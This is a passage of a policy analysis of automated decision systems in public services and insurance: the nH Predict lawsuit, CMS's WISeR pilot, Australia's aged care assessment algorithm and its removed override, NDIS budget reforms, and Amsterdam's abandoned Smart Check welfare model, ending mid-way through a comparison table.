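Gene Lokken went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth accepts that it did not cover the care he received after it refused further payment, and that his side appealed the refusal. After Lokken and another patient died, their families sued the company in November 2023, and others later joined the suit.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract, since UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who or what made the decisions, rather than on how accurate the predictions were.

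The March 2026 order gives the plaintiffs a chance to test STAT's reporting. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to produce documents on what it designed nH Predict to achieve, how much it expected to save on this care by buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. She deferred the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and added a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which can bar claims about prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could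 represent other members, or whether their main allegation was true.

### WISeR: paying companies for refusals

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS looked for companies that had already managed prior authorisation for other insurers, including Medicare Advantage plans.

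CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the companies earn money for each refusal that stands, with no such payment for an approval. CMS calculates the payment by taking the average amount Medicare spends on the refused treatment in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If a doctor treats the patient without asking for approval first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, and earns a share of what Medicare saves if it refuses.

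CMS has built in several protections. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the company pays for each new review. The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal reverses the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments or remove a company for poor performance.

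The risk of losing a payment on appeal is probably a weak deterrent by itself. In 2022 traditional Medicare refused 72,029 authorisation requests and reversed 1,323 of those refusals, less than 2 percent, at the first level of appeal. Unlimited resubmission should help more, at least for patients whose doctors have time to keep trying.

No figures seem to have been published yet on how many requests the companies have refused, or how often they were wrong. CMS has delayed including two of the planned treatments. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expects a modest effect in the first year, partly because most of the spending is on skin substitutes, where spending has grown mainly because prices rose. The pilot may not last until 2031. Members of Congress introduced a bill to block it in November 2025, and the pilot now faces possible repeal after a determination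 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

### Profit and savings targets

A profit motive and a government savings target both reward refusal. Robodebt and the extra Dutch benefit checks each had a set sum to bring in, but an insurer has no comparable point at which it has saved enough. The public also doesn't necessarily benefit from an insurer's savings. The subcommittee cites an estimate that the government spent 22 percent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2024 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

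Robodebt's officials eventually had to answer to a royal commission, and courts could rule on whether the debts were lawful. Insurers, by contrast, answer to their shareholders and to CMS, and federal law limits what patients can argue in court. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate state-law case about how UnitedHealthcare marketed its plans (Hilton, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*, 2026).

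Members can choose another insurer, but they cannot easily compare refusal rates for care they may need after a fall or stroke. CMS is testing collecting this data in 2026 and expects to require it from all plans in 2027. When the inspector general recommended that CMS collect the data regularly and investigate differences between insurers, CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

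Under WISeR, by contrast, CMS supervises the companies that refuse treatment, and its own programme keeps any savings it does not pay them.

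## Australia's aged care assessment tool

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a questionnaire whose answers go through an algorithm to set how much help an older person can get at home. Unlike UnitedHealth, which denies that its prediction tool decides how much care a patient gets, the Australian government does not deny that the IAT does this. Since 1 November 2025, the assessor who interviews the person has had to accept the funding level the algorithm produces, even if it seems plainly wrong.

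The IAT came out of an inquiry that wanted a fairer system. In February 2021 the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, which was separate from the one on Robodebt, recommended replacing two assessment programmes with a single process. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, the commission wanted independent clinical assessments that were consistent across the country. The government set up a single assessment system, with the IAT as its questionnaire. People who qualify get funding through Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, the same day as a new Aged Care Act.

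### From answers to a funding level

An assessor talks to the person at home or by telephone and fills in the IAT. It contains 11 clinically validated tools, including tests of memory and mobility, and the assessor uses those the case requires. *Aged care single assessment system*, a summary by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rule-based. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law set out its three layers.

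1. It identifies the person's functional abilities, meaning which everyday tasks they can manage.
2. It considers how well their needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and similar help.

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing Support at Home funding, a place in a programme for people with lower needs, or a finding that the person is not eligible. The first two layers are written into the Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force. The third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights come from statistical analysis of past data. The Rules do not include these equations.

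The Inspector-General argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical function in its early layers, so it can steer people towards low funding before it accounts for cognitive impairment. Someone with dementia may be physically able to shower but unsafe doing so alone. If the algorithm counts this person as independent, the later adjustment may be too small to make up for it.

The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm sets a funding level directly from the assessment answers, whereas a clinician would normally work out which services a person needs and then what they cost. People may then have to cut their care to fit the funding. Idaho's budget formula worked in much the same way.

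Another criticism, from Aged Care Insite, is that each of the 11 tools has its own error rate and the errors compound when the tools are combined. If each tool were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57 percent of assessments. This overstates the problem, because assessors seldom need every tool and many small errors would not change the funding level. But it is hard to say how often errors do change it, because, according to Aged Care Insite, there are no studies of how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need.

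### Who counts as urgent

A separate algorithm decides how long the person waits. It adds up points for six circumstances.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgently needs home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Lives in a small rural town or remote area and has waited more than six months | 1 |

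A case with five points is "urgent", four is "high" priority, two or three is "medium", and anything less is "standard". People with urgent cases should get care within a month, while the estimated wait is six to seven months for medium priority and seven to eight for standard.

Someone who urgently needs home support but meets none of the other conditions therefore gets two points and a medium priority. If they also live alone and have dementia, they get four. To reach the urgent category, at five points, they would also have to be Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, be at risk of homelessness, or have waited more than six months outside the cities and larger towns. Everyone else falls short, however ill they are. In June 2026 the government made an exception for people with motor neurone disease, who now get five points automatically.

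At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue, about one in a thousand, were classified as urgent, the top category. The Inspector-General connects this to funding, writing that the tighter the criteria, "the longer the government can take releasing additional places".

The queue had fallen to 100,191 people by the end of March 2026, but another 98,606 referrals for assessment were outstanding. The median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days. Some people are offered only 60 percent of the funding for their level at first. This scales funding for assessed need to fit a budget, much as in the worked example for Arkansas and Idaho.

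### How assessors lost the override

The department tested the IAT's questions for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining funding. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without direct consequences for funding. The scope of their review did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision, and they did not examine the modelling.

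The trial data also had gaps. Assessors used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3 percent of cases, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They also rarely used the cognitive tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This gap is a reason to check whether the finished algorithm underrates dementia, though it doesn't prove that it does.

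According to the review, the department planned substantial testing of the models before using them, and the results would help determine how far a person would have the final say. But the testing seems not to have determined this, because The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that the government decided during the 2024–25 budget process to rule out overrides. If this means the May 2024 budget, the decision came before 1 July 2024, when the department planned to start using the new classification.

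On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, a senior official sent a colleague some "dot points on override", explaining that officials had to decide funding levels by the criteria in the Rules. A new edition of the assessment manual, prepared for release on 31 October, restricted the override to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use it to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another.

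In talking points for telephone calls to the organisations that carry out assessments, the department described the new limits as a clarification based on "clear legal guidance". But it expected a question about "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Its prepared answer was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the questionnaire. It also expected to be asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, and the prepared answer was no.

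The software still had an override button, which prompted assessors to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any breaches of the guidance with the assessors' organisations when managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The contracts were worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so the organisations had good reason to discourage their staff from using the override.

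The legal explanation was probably correct, because the Rules set the criteria for each level and allowed no other result. But the government had written the Rules and could amend them, as it did within months of the launch to make an exception for motor neurone disease.

The papers do not make clear how officials weighed the risks. The department withheld much of their discussion from October 2025 under exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation.

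### Was the algorithm tested?

Critics and the department disagree about whether it tested the algorithm before launch, partly because they mean different things by testing. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before then. The department cites the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm.

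The 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for the model, but it could not test the model itself, which did not yet exist. The later assessments are better evidence because they came from ordinary, large-scale use. However, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even long use would be little evidence of accuracy unless someone compared the results with the care people turned out to need.

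### Complaints and reviews

Complaints began soon after the launch. Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes people whose assessments gave them less support than they were already receiving. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes its author's partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner had been on the third of four levels under the old programme and was put on the third of eight under the new one, with much less support. The author says they cannot afford to make up the difference, so the physiotherapy will have to stop.

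Cases like this cannot show how often the algorithm is wrong, since people who get enough help have no reason to start a petition. But in *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), a letter to the aged care minister, Sam Rae, crossbench members of parliament wrote that constituents across their electorates had reported problems with the new assessment system.

Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed wrong assessments to the information assessors entered. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". The cause could be the information in some cases and the algorithm in others. The Inspector-General has heard from many assessors that older people understate how much help they need, and an assessor is less likely to notice this over the telephone. More accurate answers would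 fix this, but they would not help someone whose answers are already correct and whose funding is still too low.

In June 2026, as its first remedy, the department began letting assessors correct errors in their answers after completing an assessment. But an assessor who disagreed with the algorithm could change the result only by changing a truthful answer.

People can also ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes.

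| Outcome of the review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The department changed or set aside 59 percent of the decisions it reconsidered, but only 24 percent of all 541 requests. As with the American insurers' appeals, neither figure is an error rate for the whole system. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have withdrawn after a new assessment solved the problem, and others because they were too ill or tired to continue.

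If the Rules bind reviewers as tightly as they do assessors, most of the 132 changes presumably came from correcting answers. That would support the department's claim that the information entered is a large part of the problem. It would also mean that reviews can do little for people whose only complaint is about the algorithm.

### The Senate votes to restore the override

The dispute reached the House of Representatives on 9 February 2026, when Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that, unlike Robodebt, the IAT still involves an assessor who interviews each older person. The IAT is closer to the Arkansas algorithm, which also kept the interview but took away the nurse's power to decide the outcome.

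In April the Ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and a right of review. Early in June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that the review would not consider human oversight of the decisions.

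Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, then introduced a bill to let assessors depart from the algorithm if they judged its result clinically inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also make the department explain in each notice how it had used the tool, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill, with backing from several parties, to return decisions about support levels to human assessors.

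On the same day, Rae announced that assessment organisations would instead be able to refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The Inspector-General thought this fell well short of an override and was unsure whether the government accepted the principle at all. She noted that elsewhere in its health system, Australia routinely trusts clinicians to decide who needs support, including for managing chronic disease under Medicare, its public health insurance.

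The Senate's vote could not change the law by itself, because the House of Representatives also has to pass a bill. The petition accuses the government of blocking the bill in the House. In late October the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no legal power to replace the algorithm's decisions.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October 2026. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers led to a funding level. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions.

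The report said that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, on 19 October 2025, a departmental official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". These descriptions can both be accurate, because regression equations are fairly easy to inspect, unlike many machine-learning models, but outsiders can inspect them only if the department publishes them. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the material to reproduce people's results.

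The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received wrong results. It therefore supports criticism of how the government makes these decisions, but it does not show whether assessors would make better ones.

The case for an override doesn't depend entirely on the algorithm's average accuracy. Suppose the algorithm sets the right level for 90 percent of people, and assessors deciding alone would do so for only 85 percent. Assessors might still improve on the algorithm's results if they overrode only the clearly absurd ones. But they might also replace correct results. The department could find out which happened more often by recording overrides and checking a sample, but it can't collect this evidence while it forbids overrides.

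The Ombudsman recommended a new law, but the department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its own narrower alternative, due to begin in January 2027. The three proposals differ over who can change a result and when.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | The assessor | The assessor's clinical judgement indicates that it is inaccurate |
| The Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate who approves the assessment | It is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
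| The government's route | The department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances |

A month later, the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report. According to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), it recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The government has announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

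### The government's case

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Arkansas made a similar case for its algorithm, but Australia also has about 100,000 people waiting for care, so giving one person an unnecessarily generous package makes it harder to help the next.

But consistency is a limited defence of a rule. If an algorithm consistently gives everyone with dementia too little support, disagreement between human assessors would at least have helped some of them.

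### Did cost drive the change?

The most direct evidence is that the government removed the override as part of a budget process. An override makes spending harder to predict, and assessors would probably use it more often to raise someone's funding than to lower it. The Taylor Fry review also notes that the department would use the trial data for budget costings as well as for the classification system, so the tool was connected to spending forecasts from an early stage.

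In her evidence, the Inspector-General lists the IAT among several features of Support at Home that were meant to achieve legitimate aims but also operate as "mechanisms for rationing access and limiting Commonwealth expenditure". She describes these consequences as unintended. *Aged care service delivery*, an earlier report by the Senate Community Affairs References Committee, had already urged the government to work towards ending the rationing of care packages, so rationing predates the algorithm.

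This evidence is weaker than that for Robodebt, where documents and testimony connect the design to a particular sum. Governments decide most large programmes through the budget, including ones that cost more than those they replace. The October 2025 messages cite the law and consistency as reasons for the limits and do not mention savings. The government also plans to increase the number of Support at Home places to 420,000 by mid-2027, almost three times the number of home care packages in 2020. Aged Care Insite says that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, but it gives no figure for the difference. Controlling costs was probably one reason for removing the override, but it is unclear how important it was.

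The change also may not save money. The Inspector-General calculates that residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person a year, and home care about A$30,000. If the algorithm saved A$5,000 a year on each person, a single early move into residential care would cancel the savings from almost 19 people. This comparison overstates the cost of such a move, because people in residential care tend to need more help wherever they live. Still, a department that looked only at its home care spending would miss the added cost of residential care, which the government also pays for.

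### Disability insurance budgets

Healthed argues that the closest parallel to the IAT is the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with disabilities. The scheme's assessment reforms appear to be moving towards tools that score disability and algorithms whose weights the government has not published. The NDIS would then raise the same question as the IAT about whether a person can replace a computer-generated budget.

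The savings target is public. The federal budget of May 2026 forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years from changes to the scheme, and a bill before the Senate that August largely kept the proposed cuts, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). SBS News expected the bill to pass that week with the opposition Coalition's support. The forecast covers all the reforms, not just the assessment tool. But officials who choose the weights in a budget formula will know roughly how much the government expects to save, and a small reduction in each person's budget would add to those savings without anyone having to refuse a particular service.

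The parliamentary debate was mostly about the size of the scheme and the speed of the cuts. Ability News reports that a Senate committee recommended passing the bill if the government published a plan for the reforms and clarified parts of it, and if the states provided the alternative services they had promised. Labor members argued that the scheme had grown far too large and had to be saved. The Coalition called the bill undercooked, the Greens wanted it withdrawn, and the independent senator David Pocock asked for more scrutiny. Critics also doubted that the states' services would be ready in time for people who lost support.

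A separate private member's bill deals more directly with automated decisions. Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*, reported in September that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and a right of review across federal services, including aged care and the NDIS.

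## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a system stopped after its pilot

Smart Check was a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications Amsterdam should investigate. The city was more cautious than Australia, which introduced its aged care algorithm nationwide and is still arguing about whether it works. Amsterdam tested Smart Check on past applications, then tried it on nearly 1,600 new ones in 2023. It abandoned the model that November because the model was no better than the caseworkers it would have replaced and the city could not show that it was fair. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, gives the fullest account of the project.

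### Fewer and fairer investigations

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to the city's enforcement staff. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit their home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait for urgently needed money while they investigate. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

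The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. In one document, it projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, so finding a mistake before the first payment can protect the applicant as well as the budget. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Smart Check's aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives the same reason but adds that welfare must remain affordable. The Dutch tax administration had also built its risk model to find errors before paying. Amsterdam's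 officials knew how badly the childcare benefits scandal had ended and wanted to avoid another.

### A model trained on people already under suspicion

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier welfare claims and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could indirectly reveal them, such as postal codes. An older Amsterdam tool, the Fraud Scorecard, had counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors.

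If an application scored above 0.56, the model sent it to the enforcement department. An employee there would check whether it needed investigating, a colleague would carry out any investigation, and someone from the income department would make the final decision. The model could therefore lead to an investigation but could not refuse anyone welfare.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of people whom staff had already picked out as suspicious, which made the data a poor match for screening everyone. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Like the tax administration's model, Smart Check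 could also pick up the biases of past investigators, as Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, pointed out.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

A model that doesn't use nationality as an input can still treat nationalities differently, because other inputs may be correlated with it. To check for this, the city ran the first version of its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applicants, who faced no consequences as a result.

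The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for this first version show how much depends on the definition of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

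The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures, but on the last it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken.

These measures are linked, because the share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose the city kept flagging 53.0 percent of non-Dutch applicants but lowered the share wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent. Only 26 percent of its flags against non-Dutch applicants could then be wrong, compared with 40 percent for Dutch applicants. Closing the gap in the share of applicants wrongly flagged would therefore widen the gap in the share of flags that are wrong. Flagging both groups at the same rate would mean overlooking more of the non-Dutch cases, because by the city's own labels about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications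 in these figures needed investigating, against 47 percent of the Dutch ones.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The first version was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

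The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers tended to make the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, data scientists reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. They needed to know people's nationality to make this correction, even though they had excluded it as an input to the model.

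In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The new version was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

### Approval from experts, refusal from recipients

The city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project. Deloitte, the consultancy that had earlier planned the tax administration's risk model, also approved it.

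The Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and people who represent them, opposed the experiment. City staff first showed the council the plan in the autumn of 2021, and its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs in the model and to remove age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the model "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later used the project as an example of participation and credited the council with "valuable input", without mentioning that it had asked the city to stop.

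Rough figures make the council's argument easier to judge. If caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants and 30 of those have done something wrong, a perfect model would spare 40 people a needless investigation, but the city would have to score all 1,000 for risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an investigation does and how much one objects to being scored, and a bias test cannot answer either question.

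Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, saw the plan in February 2023 and wrote to officials about the reweighting. He argued that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He told the journalists that the city had used every tool advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

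Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said they were being informed rather than asked to vote.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

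The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although its main purpose was to flag fewer. The share of flagged applications that needed investigating barely changed. Accounts differ on how the city made this comparison. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could only compare it with their earlier results. If Lighthouse Reports is right, some of the difference could have come from a change in who was applying.

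The bias also returned, this time against different groups.

| | Caseworkers | First version, in tests | Reweighted version, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex more often wrongly flagged | Women | Men | Women |

Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The journalists' analysis also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a difference the city had not checked for.

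The model flagged too many applicants because more than half the cases in its training data deserved investigation, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold above 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city might have overcorrected for nationality, but the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not tried to correct that gap.

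Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the women and 82 of the men, a gap of 22 percent. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes equally. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags in each group. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and a pilot of this size could hardly have ruled that out.

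### Why the city could stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure before the decision.

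The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, although its own staff did much of the work, which is hard to cost. At the projected saving of €2.4 million a year, Smart Check would have recovered this money in under three months, so there was a financial case for continuing.

There is no sign that Amsterdam had budgeted for the saving forecast from Smart Check. Robodebt's savings were already in the national budget, and Dutch ministries expected a return on the extra benefit checks they paid for. Groot Wassink only had to give up a forecast. The pilot had also made that forecast less believable, because the saving depended on the model choosing cases better than staff did.

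Stopping was also easy in practice because Amsterdam still had caseworkers who could resume the screening immediately. The team had also decided in advance what it would measure. De Koning contrasted the city's wish to "see if it was going to work" with the attitude that a project must work whatever happens.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports had asked for the model's code and documents in January 2023, before the pilot, and the city had handed them over straight away. The city later ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. This arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, but it would have struggled to hide a bad pilot from people who already had the model.

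Even so, the decision depended largely on one politician. In October 2023, responding to a report by the local audit office, the executive promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) also shows that the executive opposed a ban on algorithms and agreed with the auditors that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. So the city had not turned against such tools in general when it dropped Smart Check a few weeks later.

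### Did the safeguards work?

On a favourable reading, the city's safeguards worked. The city looked for bias, found it, tried to correct it, tested the correction on a limited number of people and stopped when it failed. It also let outsiders examine the model. Some applicants went through needless investigations during the pilot, but far fewer than would have if the city had introduced the model permanently because of its good test results.

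Some people who accept this account still question the decision to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a blog post about the investigation, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) recommended compensating people whom such a system wrongly classifies, and judging the system by whether its good and bad outcomes together improve on the existing procedure. Smart Check would have failed that test too, at least in the form the city tried, because it led to more investigations without choosing them any better.

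The Participation Council objected to the system's purpose. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A mistake by such an algorithm would mean only an unnecessary offer of help, as with Los Angeles County's homelessness model.

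Amnesty International makes a broader version of this argument. It wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them in the meantime. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports strikingly little evidence that they work. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for ministries, would allow them for welfare only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

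The pilot supports the critics' doubts about effectiveness, but it cannot show that the purpose was wrong, because a better model might have reduced needless investigations. Still, the safeguards gave people who objected to the purpose no way to stop the project. The council asked the city to end it in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, and the city continued until the model failed by the city's own criteria. If the model had passed, officials would probably have kept it, even though the council's objection would have been the same. A later administration that was short of money could then have lowered the threshold.

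Since then the city has looked more closely at the process around case selection. In a 2024 letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink acknowledged that the city had put too much emphasis in recent years on checking whether applications were lawful. He promised lower fines and shorter repayment periods for debts people had run up by accident. National law treats every failure to report required information as fraud, which limits how far the city can go.

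He also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can reveal errors among people nobody suspects, so the city could see whether its staff were singling out some groups without good reason. They would also have provided better training data for Smart Check than the 3,400 investigations it was trained on. The city promised a separate report on human bias in its welfare decisions but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

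## What the cases share, and the warning signs they gave

Smart Check is the only system described so far that officials dropped after a pilot. The table lists it with seven systems that went into full use. For nH Predict, the table gives the setting that the people suing UnitedHealth allege was changed, which the company denies.

| Case | Original purpose | Pressure | Setting changed | Kind of system | Who had to prove their case | How it ended |
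|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Choosing which benefit files staff should check | Savings counted in the budget | An unexplained mismatch became a debt | Fixed rules | The recipient | Government stopped relying on averaging alone in 2019, then paid refunds and two settlements |
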